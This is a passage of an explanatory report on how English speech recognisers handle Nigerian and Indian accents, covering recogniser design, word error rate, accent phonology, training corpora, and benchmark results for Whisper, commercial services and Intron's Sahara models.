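# Accent Coverage in English Speech Recognition: Adaptation Methods and the Evidence on Nigerian and Indian English

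## How does a speech recogniser work, and why does an accent raise its error rate?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, convert speech into text. They produce subtitles, take dictation, draft medical records and let a bank's software act on what a caller says. English has far more transcribed speech for training them than most languages do, but their error rate in English still depends a good deal on where the speaker learned the language.

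India and Nigeria both have large English-speaking populations. India's 2011 census counted 128.5 million English speakers, according to *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026), a paper on identifying Indian languages from audio. Only about 260,000 of them spoke English as their first language. Wiltshire's *Uniformity and Variability in the Indian English Accent* gives a slightly lower total from the same census, over 122 million. Both totals are about a tenth of India's population at the time. Nigeria has no comparable census count. Estimates range from tens of millions to well over one hundred million, depending on how much English a person must know and whether speakers of Nigerian Pidgin are included. English is Nigeria's official language, and *The Monophthongs of Formal Nigerian English* (Jamakovic and Fuchs, 2019) calls Nigerian English the most widely spoken African variety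 of the language.

### From sound to text

When a speaker says "please send money to Ogochukwu today" into a phone (Ogochukwu is an Igbo given name), the microphone produces a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts this list into overlapping slices, usually 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy of each slice in about 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. A vowel appears as a few horizontal bars, which are the resonances of the mouth. An "s" appears as a smear of high-frequency energy. The "p" of "please", said by an American, appears as a brief silence, a burst and then a few hundredths of a second of breath before the voice starts.

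The next stage is the encoder, a neural network of many layers that turns each stretch of the spectrogram into a list of numbers representing the sound in its context. Fernandes and Choudhary's model identifies the language of a clip instead of transcribing it, but its front half is typical. It takes a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, condenses the slices into 40-millisecond frames, and passes them through 17 layers. Accent seems to show up early in such a network. *Accented Speech Recognition* (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, cites an analysis of DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser, in which the first recurrent layer held the most information about accent.

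Designs differ mainly in what follows the encoder. In a CTC model (connectionist temporal classification) almost nothing does. For every frame the model gives a probability to each letter, or each fragment of a word, and to a "blank" symbol. A simple rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "t t · i i · n", with dots for blanks, becomes "tin". Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text, and the probability of a text Y given the audio X is the sum over all of them:

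$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{a\,\to\,Y}\;\prod_{t} p(a_t\mid X)$$

Here *a* is a sequence that collapses to Y, and *t* counts the frames. Training raises this sum for the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the audio. The probabilities in the product do not depend on earlier letters, so the model has no language model (a component that scores how likely a string of words is) beyond what the encoder learns about spelling. If a speaker says "thin" with a "t", a CTC model will tend to write "tin". An unfamiliar name comes out as letters that sound about right, perhaps "ogochuku". Engineers often add a separate language model afterwards.

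An encoder-decoder model has a second network, the decoder, that writes the text piece by piece. At each step it draws both on the encoder's output and on the pieces already written:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{u} p(y_u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{u-1},X)$$

Whisper, which OpenAI first released in 2022, is the best-known encoder-decoder recogniser; its large-v3 version has 1.55 billion parameters. Because each piece of text it outputs depends on the pieces before it, the decoder also acts as a language model. After "she is tall and", the word "thin" is so much likelier than "tin" that the consonant hardly matters. This bias towards likely words causes errors when the correct word is rare, because common English words then outscore an Igbo name. It can also produce hallucinations, which are words that nobody spoke.

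Whisper's decoder writes a language tag before any words, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that tag. Automatic language labels are sometimes wrong on a large scale. According to Fernandes and Choudhary, most of the speech OpenAI had collected as Welsh for training Whisper to translate was actually English.

The newest design replaces the decoder with a pretrained large language model. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model continues from them with a transcript, much as it would continue from a typed prompt. The language model has been trained on many times more text than the transcripts of any speech corpus contain, and that text may well include the name Ogochukwu. This training also gives it a much stronger bias toward what people normally write, which can lead it to replace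 a speaker's unusual phrasing with more common wording.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program lines up the recogniser's text with this reference so as to need the fewest corrections. It counts substitutions (S, a wrong word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an added word), and divides by N, the number of words spoken:

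$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Say the recogniser turns the sentence about Ogochukwu into "please send money to go chuck today".

| Spoken | please | send | money | to | | Ogochukwu | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written** | please | send | money | to | go | chuck | today |
| **Error** | | | | | insertion | substitution | |

Two errors in six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 33.3%. Five of the six words are correct, but the transcript no longer identifies who should receive the payment. WER counts an error in a name the same as an error in "the".

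Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because words the recogniser inserts count as errors, but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. If someone says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes I will", it has made two errors on one spoken word, a WER of 200%. WER is therefore not the share of words the recogniser missed, although the two are close at low rates.

To calculate the error rate for a whole test set, researchers add up the errors in all the recordings and divide by the total number of words, usually after text normalisation, which removes differences of case, punctuation and number format. This single figure can hide a group of speakers for whom the recogniser barely works. Aksënova and colleagues describe two remedies. Researchers can score each recording separately and report the median and the 90th percentile, the rate that only the worst tenth of recordings exceed.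 They can also compute a rate for each group of speakers and weight it by the number of people in the group.

### Accent, variety and language

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A variety, such as Nigerian English, usually has several accents, along with words and grammar of its own. Pronunciation causes errors in a different part of a recogniser than vocabulary and grammar do. In the probabilistic terms used by Aksënova and colleagues, pronunciation changes the relation between sounds and written symbols, while grammar and vocabulary change which texts are likely. For example, Nigerians say "next tomorrow" for the day after tomorrow and "okada" for a motorcycle taxi. A recogniser whose training text lacks "okada" will get the word wrong whatever the speaker's accent.

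Code-switching means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence. A clause in Hindi is not accented English, however short it is. In code-switched speech, more than half of the embedded stretches last only 200 to 400 milliseconds, about a word, according to research that Fernandes and Choudhary cite. They also cite a study that found mixing in about 17% of Hindi–English social media posts. In the 2011 census, 26.0% of Indians reported a second language, so several hundred million people could code-switch.

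Nigerian Pidgin is a separate language, a creole with mostly English-derived words and its own grammar, and over 60 million people speak it. "Wetin you dey do?" means "What are you doing?". Testing an English recogniser on that sentence measures how well it handles another language. In real speech, however, there is no sharp border between Pidgin and English. Gut's *The prosody of Nigerian English* describes a range from Pidgin to something close to southern British speech, and studies Standard Nigerian English, the variety most university-educated Nigerians speak. A test set labelled "Nigerian" could contain speech from anywhere along that range.

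### The sounds of Indian English

Linguists have been describing the sound system of Indian English for about fifty years, and they agree on a core of features that most speakers share whatever their first language. Wiltshire and Harnsberger (2006) list the best documented. Many speakers pronounce "t" and "d" as retroflex stops, made with the tip of the tongue curled back, though some alternate between these and the usual English sounds. Many also pronounce the "th" of "thin" and "this" as stops made against the teeth.

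Many speakers of Indian English begin both "tin" and "thin" with a stop and distinguish them by tongue position, whereas British and American speakers begin "tin" with a stop and "thin" with a hiss of air. A recogniser trained on American speech receives two stops, neither of which quite matches the one it has learned. Retroflex stops also lower the third resonance of the neighbouring vowel, a cue that in American speech mostly signals an "r".

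Some descriptions report that Indian speakers also use the puff of breath after "p", "t" and "k" inconsistently, and others that they leave it out altogether. English listeners rely on that breath at the start of a word, so a "pat" without it resembles "bat". Hindi speakers can produce it, since Hindi uses it to tell words apart in its four-way series of stops.

Fernandes and Choudhary add two more shared features: a merger of "v" and "w", which makes "vest" and "west" sound alike, and a rhythm that differs from that of British English in duration, loudness and pitch. Not all speakers merge "v" and "w", and educated speakers may well keep some difference. Beyond the shared features, a speaker's first language affects their vowels, "r" sounds and intonation. The standard description of Indian English allows speakers to either pronounce or drop the "r" in "car".

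### The sounds of Nigerian English

Nigerian speakers share fewer consonant habits and differ more sharply by first language. The fullest recent description is Gombe's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers* (2021). In 2019 Gombe recorded 60 men aged 18 to 40, 15 each with Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri and Yoruba as their first language. They read passages and a word list, described pictures and talked freely. Gombe transcribed five speakers from each group in phonetic detail, so the account below rests mostly on one linguist's transcriptions and on a small, fairly educated, all-male sample.

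| English sound | Hausa speakers | Igbo speakers | Yoruba speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "th" in "thought" | "t" or "s" | "t" | "t" |
| "th" in "there" | "z" when reading, often "d" in free speech | "d" | "d" |
| "p" and "f" | often one sound, an "f" made with both lips | as in British English | as in British English |
| "v" | "b" at the start of a syllable | mostly "v" | "v", but "f" at the end of a word |
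| "h" | kept | mostly kept | often dropped ("house" as "ouse") or added ("end" as "hend") |
| final "d" after another consonant | dropped ("find" as "fine") | "t" ("end" as "ent") | "t" |

Some of these habits turn one English word into another. A Yoruba speaker may pronounce "sing" as "sink". Hausa speakers mostly leave out the past-tense "-ed", so "explained" becomes "explain". Every such word that the recogniser transcribes as it sounds counts as an error in the WER. Hausa speakers also break up groups of consonants with a short vowel, as in "filoor" for "floor".

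The larger mergers are among vowels. All four groups pronounce "cut" much like "cot", although Hausa and Kanuri speakers sometimes use an "a" sound in such words. "Earth" has an "a" in the north and an "e" in the south. Jamakovic and Fuchs measured 811 vowels in the formal speech of nine educated Igbo speakers and found that thirteen English vowels had merged into nine, a set that closely resembles the vowels of Igbo. First-language influence should be weakest in formal speech. They measured the middle of each vowel, so vowels that match there may still differ in how their sound changes from beginning to end, and a recogniser could in principle use that difference.

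Nigerian English accents follow geography only loosely. In Gombe's acoustic measurements, Yoruba speakers were closer to northern Kanuri speakers than to their Igbo neighbours in the vowel of "cut", and closer to Hausa speakers than to Igbo speakers in the vowel of "nurse". One possible reason is that many English teachers in northern schools come from the south. Accent also changes with speaking style. Igbo speakers who produced a British "th" when reading aloud went back to "t" in conversation. Many tests of recognisers use read sentences, so the accents in them may be milder than those in actual use.

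People often describe the rhythm of Nigerian English as "syllable-timed", with every syllable about equally long. Gut compared five Nigerian speakers with one British speaker and found that neighbouring syllables varied in length just as much in the Nigerian speech as in the British. But some of the Nigerians made their vowels more equal in length than the British speaker did, especially when retelling a story in their own words. British English shortens and blurs the vowels of unstressed syllables more than Nigerian English does. Nearly every syllable in the Nigerian speech also carried a level tone, as in the local tone languages. The result is tentative because the study had only one British speaker, but it suggests that Nigerian speakers pronounce small words such as "of" and "to" more fully than speakers in American recordings do.

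### Why the training speech matters

None of these features is inherently harder to transcribe. A recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from pairs of recordings and transcripts. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" identically, and recognisers still transcribe them well because American recordings contain many examples of the merger and the surrounding words usually show which word is meant. But if nearly every "cut" in the training recordings has an American or British vowel, and the vowel a Nigerian uses in "cut" appears only in words like "cot", the model learns to associate that vowel with "cot". The Hausa "f" made with both lips is a different problem because the recordings contain hardly any examples of it. In models with a strong decoder, context corrects some of these errors, but it helps least with names, which the surrounding words often don't predict. More training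 speech cannot remove all the added errors, because a merger leaves a few more pairs of words that only context can distinguish.

The common English corpora are mostly American and British. LibriSpeech, for years the standard training and test set, consists of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading old books aloud, most of them American. TIMIT covers only American dialects. OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and published a breakdown by language, but not by accent. In *Learning Nigerian accent embeddings from speech* (2021), Afonja, Mudele and colleagues looked for Nigerian recordings and found few. One large crowdsourced collection had about 1% southern African speech and no Nigerian speech. A Google corpus of Nigerian English had just over 3,000 sentences and no labels for the speakers' accents. Afonja, Mudele and colleagues contributed 919 recordings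 of their own.

Fernandes and Choudhary have since assembled 13,039 hours of Indian-accented English, more than for any Indian language in their collection. But four fifths of it is recorded university-level lectures, which represent only a narrow part of how 128.5 million people speak English.

An experiment by Aksënova and colleagues gives direct evidence that a recogniser's accuracy on accented speech depends on the speech it was trained on. They added about 45 hours of transcribed speech in various accents and dialects to the final training of a recogniser pretrained on untranscribed audio. WER on their accented test set fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while WER on a control set of short spoken queries stayed at 6.7%. They describe the added speech as "in-domain", meaning that it resembled the test speech in more than accent, so similar recording conditions and topics may account for part of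 the gain. In another experiment they changed only the pretraining. A model pretrained on untranscribed YouTube audio reached a WER of 4.7% on recordings by native speakers of some 200 languages, against 8.2% for a model with no pretraining. A further round of training on additional YouTube speech reduced that to 4.0%. These are 2022 models, and developers have since trained on far larger and more varied collections.

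An accent is unseen if it is absent from a recogniser's training data, and a test on an unseen accent is zero-shot. In a few-shot test, the recogniser first adapts to a small amount of speech from the target accent, perhaps a few minutes. When a company trains a model on undisclosed web audio, nobody outside the company can be sure that an accent is unseen, and many papers call a test zero-shot simply because the model was not trained further for the study.

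Unseen accents also differ in how similar they are to the accents in the training data. Afonja and colleagues trained a small network to tell Yoruba, Igbo and Edo speakers apart by their English. It identified the accent correctly in 69.5% of recordings from speakers it had not trained on, about twice the rate expected from guessing, although the test set was only about a tenth of a small corpus. In the network's internal representation, the Yoruba and Edo accents were close together and the Igbo accent was far from both. If this pattern holds up, a recogniser trained on Yoruba speakers should lose less accuracy on Edo speakers than on Igbo speakers, even though both accents are unseen.

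## How well do recognisers transcribe Nigerian English?

On recordings of Nigerian English, the better general-purpose recognisers have a word error rate (WER) of about 25% to 32%. One of them, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, has a WER of 2.0% on the American audiobook readings of LibriSpeech. Error rates vary widely with the material, with 12% on some conversations between Africans and over 60% on short recordings of African names. Much of the evidence comes from Intron, a Nigerian start-up that sells speech recognition for African accents and languages. Its staff ran the largest tests and also built the recogniser that performs best in most of them.

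### AfriSpeech-200

*AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) contains 200.7 hours of read English from 2,463 speakers in 13 countries. The speakers reported 120 accents, mostly named after their first languages. The 1,979 Nigerian speakers contributed 142.4 hours. When it was released, Common Voice, a large crowdsourced collection, had less than 10 hours of African English, and the Nigerian corpus that Afonja and colleagues had released in 2021 had less than two.

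Intron supplied the recordings, in which speakers read aloud sentences shown on a web page, using their natural accent. The team wanted a recogniser that doctors could dictate to, so about 62% of the clips are clinical, and speakers also read punctuation marks aloud. The sentences came from Wikipedia, African news sites and biomedical articles. Most of these texts contain few African names, so the team also prepared 140 template sentences and filled in the people, places and organisations at random from lists. The longest list held over 90,000 African names from records of the transatlantic slave trade. The template sentences make up about 30% of the corpus, and many speakers must have read out names from languages they did not know.

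Reviewers listened to 10 to 30 clips from each new speaker before admitting them to paid work. They then checked a tenth of each speaker's clips at regular intervals and dropped anyone if they rejected more than 30% of the checked clips. They could not verify the accent labels because the team had no native speakers of most of the languages.

The test set contains 18.8 hours of speech from 750 speakers, none of whom appear in the training set. This table gives the WER for speakers of five first languages before fine-tuning.

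| First language | Test clips | Whisper | Microsoft Azure | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba (Nigeria) | 575 | 32.7% | 36.4% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | 319 | 33.8% | 39.3% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 168 | 35.8% | 45.7% | 63.3% | 48.8% |
| Swahili (mostly East Africa) | 485 | 19.2% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 30.5% |
| Afrikaans (South Africa) | 49 | 14.2% | 20.2% | 44.3% | 20.9% |

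Every system did worse on the three Nigerian groups than on Swahili speakers, by 13.5 to 16.6 percentage points for Whisper. All the groups drew on the same pool of sentences and used the same web page, so this is better evidence of an accent gap than a comparison between two separate corpora. But a group that happened to read more clinical sentences would score worse for that reason alone, since Whisper-large's error rate was 24.0% on the general sentences in the test set and 37.5% on the clinical ones.

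The absolute error rates in the table are too high. Whisper-large got 16.7% on LibriSpeech under the same scoring but below 3% in other tests, probably because the scoring counted formatting differences as errors. Medical abbreviations raised the rates further. If a speaker read "breast CA" as "breast cancer" and the recogniser wrote "breast cancer", it was marked wrong. The results also date from 2023. Fine-tuning on the corpus's training set has since lowered the Nigerian rates, and so has the newer Whisper-large-v3, which got 26.5% on the corpus in a 2025 test with more forgiving scoring.

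The corpus also covers many smaller Nigerian languages, and the results for these vary widely. Whisper's error rate was 14.7% on speakers who gave their accent as Brass, a town in the Niger Delta, and 83.0% on Bini speakers. On the Bini clips, Azure's error rate was 84.0% and Amazon's was 106.1%. There are only 76 Bini clips, perhaps from nine or ten people, since test speakers recorded eight or nine clips each on average. Bad recordings or mismatched transcripts seem a more likely cause of an 83% error rate than accent.

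### Nineteen systems on seven corpora

In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, testing 19 recognisers without further training. Their text normalisation also removed fillers such as "uh". All five authors work at Intron.

Six of their seven corpora are AfriSpeech-200, about 50 spontaneous conversations, parliamentary debates from four countries, 25 simulated consultations between Nigerian doctors and patients, a set of short recordings called AfriNames, and 16 private call-centre recordings. The seventh, AfriSpeech-Countries, mostly regroups material from the others by country. Only the consultations are purely Nigerian. The table gives the WER of three general systems and of Intron's own Sahara V2 on each kind of speech.

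| Speech | Whisper-large-v3 | Azure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sahara V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences (AfriSpeech-200) | 26.5% | 28.4% | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Conversations | 13.5% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Parliamentary debates | 20.0% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| Nigerian consultations | 31.8% | 29.2% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Call centres | 24.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% | 13.5% |
| AfriNames: names | 73.1% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 12.4% |
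| AfriNames: voice commands | 31.6% | 23.4% | 36.9% | 7.9% |
| AfriNames: numbers | 18.1% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 4.3% |

In the figures reported by Ashungafac and colleagues, the better systems made about half as many errors on spontaneous conversations as on read sentences, although the paper concludes that recognisers do worse on conversation than on read speech. The read sentences were probably harder because they are full of drug names, abbreviations and African names. The consultations combine medical vocabulary with spontaneous speech, and the better general systems have error rates between 27% and 32% on them.

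Some systems had very high word error rates (WERs) on conversation. IBM's Granite had a WER of 99.6% and Nvidia's Canary-Qwen 96.6%, compared with 20.7% and 18.2% on the parliamentary debates. Recording length probably explains the difference. The debate clips average 16 seconds and the conversations about eight minutes, and the team passed every recording to the recognisers whole. A recogniser that stops transcribing an eight-minute conversation after the first half-minute will have a WER near 100% whatever the speaker's accent.

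General systems fail most consistently on names. On the name recordings, the 17 systems from makers other than Intron had WERs ranging from 60.1% for Amazon to 84.9% for Google's Chirp V3. These clips last 2.5 seconds on average, so the decoder has almost no context, and its bias towards common English words makes errors more likely. Olatunji and colleagues observed in 2023 that recognisers handle "Lauren" and "Bryan" well but fail on "Ogochukwu".

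Recognisers transcribe names more accurately in longer utterances, but still often get them wrong. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, ran Whisper-large-v3 on 500 recordings from a public corpus of Nigerian-accented English. Whisper got at least one name wrong in 51.8% of the recordings that contained names. Bao mainly studied systems that answer spoken questions by searching documents, where a wrong name misdirects the search. In one example, a synthetic Nigerian voice asked about the film "Hanuman Patal Vijay" and Whisper wrote "Honourable Peter Vijay". With a synthetic American voice, it wrote "Hanuman Patil Vijay", which is one letter off.

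### Nigeria compared with other countries

Ashungafac and colleagues also report error rates by country. For Nigeria, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9%, Azure 26.4% and Whisper-large-v3 26.5%. For Kenya, the same three scored 20.4%, 17.6% and 16.7%. The paper gives averages over all systems of 31.0% for Nigeria and 24.4% for Kenya, although the Nigerian rates in its table average 29.9%. CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, raises the average in both countries. It scored about 75% in each, so its errors had little to do with accent. The medians, which such outliers barely affect, are 27.8% for Nigeria and 20.8% for Kenya.

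Differences in the test material may explain part of this seven-point gap. The country sets mix read sentences, parliamentary debates and AfriNames recordings, apparently in different proportions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe failed on the debates, with a WER of 64.4%. Its WER was about 60% for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, but about 15% for Rwanda and Uganda, which contributed no debates. Its 40.0% for Nigeria suggests that debates make up a smaller share of the Nigerian set than of the Ghanaian, Kenyan and South African sets. If so, read sentences and names make up a larger share, and most systems make more errors on both than on debates. The material can hardly explain the whole gap, since Nigerian speakers also had clearly higher error rates than Swahili speakers in 2023, when both groups' recordings drew on one pool of sentences.

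Published error rates for "African English" can be much lower than this, depending on the recordings tested. In *AfriVox*, another study led by Intron staff, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper-large had an error rate of 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200, but 10.1% on NCHLT, a South African corpus, and 12.5% on African recordings from Common Voice. They suspect that the two older corpora were in the models' training data. That may be true, but the NCHLT sample also has only eight speakers with one accent, and the Common Voice sample lasts under seven minutes. Neither sample is comparable to clinical sentences read by 750 people, or is much evidence about Nigerian English.

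### Does Sahara V2 halve the error rate?

Ashungafac and colleagues report a WER of 12.83% for Sahara V2 on Nigerian speakers, less than half that of any general system. This figure is probably a mistake. The table below compares the rates they report for Sahara V2 by country with those they report elsewhere by type of speech.

| Country or region | Rate by country | Rate by type of speech |
|---|---|---|
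| Nigeria | 12.83% | 11.83% (AfriSpeech-200) |
| Ghana | 12.02% | 12.02% (conversations) |
| Kenya | 13.01% | 13.01% (parliamentary debates) |
| Rwanda | 18.09% | 18.09% (Nigerian consultations) |
| Uganda | 11.66% | 11.66% (AfriNames, all parts) |
| South Africa | 13.45% | 13.45% (call centres) |
| North Africa | 15.98% | 15.98% (very short clips) |

Six of the seven figures match to two decimal places, and the first six rows follow the order of the corpora in the original table. Nigeria's figure differs from the AfriSpeech-200 figure by one digit. It looks as though someone copied the wrong row into the country table and made a typing error. Sahara V2 therefore has no trustworthy published error rate for Nigerian speakers as a group.

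Ashungafac and colleagues make other slips. They write that Distil-Whisper, a smaller version of Whisper, had the lowest error rate on the parliamentary debates, at 11.5%, just ahead of Sahara V2 at 12.01%, but those are the rates for conversations. Their table gives 18.0% and 13.0% for the debates, so Sahara V2 was well ahead. Sahara V2's reported rate of 11.66% on AfriNames cannot be right either. It scored 12.4% on the names, which make up just under half of the clips, and less than 8% on the rest, so its overall rate could not be much above 10%. Both slips make Sahara V2 look worse than it should, which suggests carelessness rather than bias in its favour.

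The results by type of speech, if they are accepted, give a better idea of Sahara V2's advantage. On the Nigerian consultations it made about a third fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general system. On debates it made 28% fewer than the best general system. On conversations it had no advantage, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same error rate and Distil-Whisper and Nvidia's smallest Parakeet model had slightly lower ones. Only on the AfriNames recordings was its error rate less than half that of every competitor. On read sentences its rate was less than half that of most competitors, but Mistral's Voxtral scored 20.2% to Sahara V2's 11.8%.

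Those are also the two kinds of speech where Intron had the greatest advantage. AfriSpeech-200 is about 7% of the full collection, so the full collection must be nearly 3,000 hours. Ashungafac and colleagues describe Sahara's training data only as "diverse African English data". If that includes the rest of the collection, Sahara V2 was trained on sentences made with the same templates and recorded through the same web page as the test sentences. That would be a good way to build a recogniser for Nigerian doctors, but it would make Sahara V2's lead larger on this test than on anyone else's recordings.

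The first version of Sahara had an error rate of 15.9% on Nigerian speech, a figure not affected by the copying problem. This was about 40% lower than the rate for Whisper-large-v3. A sizeable advantage on Nigerian speech is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not support the claim that Sahara "more than halves" errors. Settling the question would require an outside tester and recordings that Intron has never held.

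Intron's later publications do not help answer this question. The company launched Sahara V2 in March 2026, and TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (2026) lists Nigerian Pidgin among the new languages. In WeeTracker's *A Nigerian Startup’s Newest Model Is Crushing OpenAI And Google*, the company reports a 68.6% advantage on African names, organisations and places, by its own benchmarks. According to ITWeb Africa's *Intron launches African speech model*, the next version, Sahara V2.5, averaged 34.3% across 12 African languages, again by Intron's own measurement, but that average does not cover English.

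### Tests from outside Intron

*Transcribing Diverse Voices* (Weilinghoff, 2025) reports the most careful independent test. It used 13 hours of Nigerian recordings from the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable speech from many countries. The recordings include news broadcasts, school lessons, courtroom cross-examinations and parliamentary debates. The study compared them with about 12 hours of Scottish recordings of the same kinds. Whisper-large-v3 had an average error rate of 29% on Nigerian speech and 26% on Scottish speech. The smallest Whisper model, tiny, averaged 54% on the Nigerian files and 32% on the Scottish ones.

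Error rates varied widely between files, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across the Nigerian ones. Whisper transcribed some recordings in the study almost perfectly, but its WER exceeded 100% on others. Weilinghoff fitted a statistical model to explain the variation. Bad sound, multiple speakers and some kinds of text all raised the error rate substantially. With these factors controlled for, the difference between Nigeria and Scotland was no longer statistically significant.

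This does not show that Whisper transcribes the two varieties equally well. Scottish speech still had fewer estimated errors, but the margin of error was nearly twice the size of the estimated difference, so a moderate gap in either direction would fit the data. Scottish English is also hard for recognisers, because it differs from the American and southern British speech that dominates most training corpora. Some of the errors in both countries come from hesitations and false starts, which the linguists transcribed but Whisper tends to leave out.

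*Nollywood* (2024), an earlier study of speech in Nigerian films, reported far worse results, with a WER of 124% for Whisper on one film and nearly 94% on the International Corpus of English. It also reported that Whisper had written some of the Nigerian English in Arabic script and some in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, probably because the model started from the wrong language tag. Weilinghoff measured a WER of 29% on Nigerian recordings from the same project, so the 94% looks like the result of a fault in the set-up rather than a measure of how well Whisper handles the accent.

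*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) describes an older collection of almost 40 hours of relaxed video calls between friends, with speakers of more than 40 accents. Whisper's word error rate was 19.7% on the test part overall, against 2.7% on LibriSpeech. All three recognisers tested did worse on Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican speakers. The paper gives the rates for each variety only in a chart, and these could include only calls in which both friends spoke the same variety, so the study is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size. Whisper and an unnamed commercial system were more even across varieties than the third recogniser, an academic model trained on less data.

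Whisper-large-v3 had an average WER of 28.9% on Bao's 500 Nigerian recordings and a median of 22.0%, because a minority of very bad results pulled up the average. Bao also had one synthetic Nigerian voice and one synthetic American voice read the same three sets of questions. Whisper's WER was higher for the Nigerian voice on all three: 14.5% against 9.4%, 17.1% against 13.6%, and 7.9% against 5.2%. Both voices read identical sentences, so unequal material can't explain the gap, as it might in the country comparisons. But each accent had only one voice, and synthetic speech has no background noise or hesitation, which may be why the error rate was much higher on the real recordings.

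The four published error rates for Whisper-large-v3 on Nigerian speech, two from Intron's benchmark and two from outside tests, all lie between 26.5% and 31.8%. They are this close partly by luck, since the recordings and scoring differ. Still, the outside tests give no sign that Intron has exaggerated how badly general systems transcribe Nigerian speech.

These tests lack new models. Whisper-large-v3 dates from 2023, and the newest general systems in Intron's English benchmark date from 2025. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash, but on African languages, not English. On spontaneous speech, Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.9% in Hausa, 29.6% in Yoruba and 42.5% in Igbo.

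Many Nigerians mix English with other Nigerian languages in the same conversation, and tests on English alone miss the errors this causes. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven recent systems on 2,000 utterances that mix English and Yoruba. Nearly all got more than 97% of the Yoruba words wrong. They recognised the English words far better, and their errors clustered at the points where speakers switched into Yoruba. Weilinghoff similarly found that when speakers switched into Nigerian Pidgin, Whisper sometimes began repeating phrases that nobody had said. A clinic or call centre in Lagos that chose a recogniser by its error rate on English sentences could therefore get more errors than it expected.

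## How well do recognisers transcribe Indian English?

On Svarah, the main public test of Indian English, OpenAI's Whisper-large had a word error rate (WER) of 7.2% in 2023. Whisper's error rates on Nigerian English are about four times as high, but the Indian and Nigerian recordings have little in common. Svarah consists of clear speech by fluent, university-educated people who checked their own recordings for background noise. On real psychiatric interviews in Indian English, six recent systems had error rates from 14.2% to 74.6%. Developers have released stronger recognisers since 2023, and in one comparison a newer model did almost as well on Indian speakers as on Australian ones. Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell recognisers.

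### The Svarah test

Before 2023, researchers had little Indian speech to test on. The Speech Accent Archive, in which people from around the world read the same short paragraph aloud, had about 1,500 speakers, of whom 59 were Indian and contributed 26 minutes of speech in total. AccentDB had eight speakers. The larger Indian sets contained lectures by science and engineering professors at leading institutes.

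In 2023, Javed, Joshi and colleagues published a broader test, *Svarah*. Most of the team worked at AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The test has 9.6 hours of English from 117 people, 54 men and 63 women, who lived in 65 districts and had 19 first languages. The four age bands, from 18–30 to over 60, are about equal in size. The team writes that they recruited three to five speakers for each language, but 117 speakers across 19 languages is an average of just over six.

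Speakers recorded themselves with a phone app. Each read five sentences from Wikipedia, which gave 1.4 hours of read speech. They also chose topics from a list of 28 hobbies and nine subject areas and answered four questions on each topic in their own words. These answers make up 6.4 hours, two thirds of the test. The other 1.7 hours are everyday requests people make to a phone, such as ordering groceries, sending money, or checking on a pension claim or a passport. Students who had done all their schooling in English cut the recordings into sentences and transcribed them.

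Several choices in how Svarah was collected make it easier to transcribe than ordinary Indian English. The team found speakers through a network of professional translators and took only people fluent in English. The lowest education level listed is a university degree. After each recording, the app played the clip back, and speakers had to check that it had no background noise and was audible at half volume. Many of India's English speakers are less fluent, and they often speak to their phones in noisier places.

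### The results from 2023

Javed and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper, five other open models, and Google's and Microsoft's (Azure) speech services on Svarah. For comparison, they used LibriSpeech and recordings of native English speakers from the Speech Accent Archive.

| Recogniser | Transcribed English in training | Svarah | Native speakers, Speech Accent Archive | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
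| Whisper-large | 438,000 hours | 7.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Whisper-medium | 438,000 hours | 8.3% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Whisper-base | 438,000 hours | 13.6% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Nvidia Conformer | 24,500 hours | 14.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Data2Vec | 960 hours | 24.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 hours | 24.9% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| HuBERT | 960 hours | 25.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| WavLM | 100 hours | 33.7% | 9.2% | 3.4% |
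| Google, Indian English setting | not disclosed | 20.7% | 63.7% | – |
| Azure, US English setting | not disclosed | 20.9% | 24.2% | – |
| Azure, Indian English setting | not disclosed | 21.3% | 30.1% | – |
| Google, US English setting | not disclosed | 30.0% | 16.8% | – |

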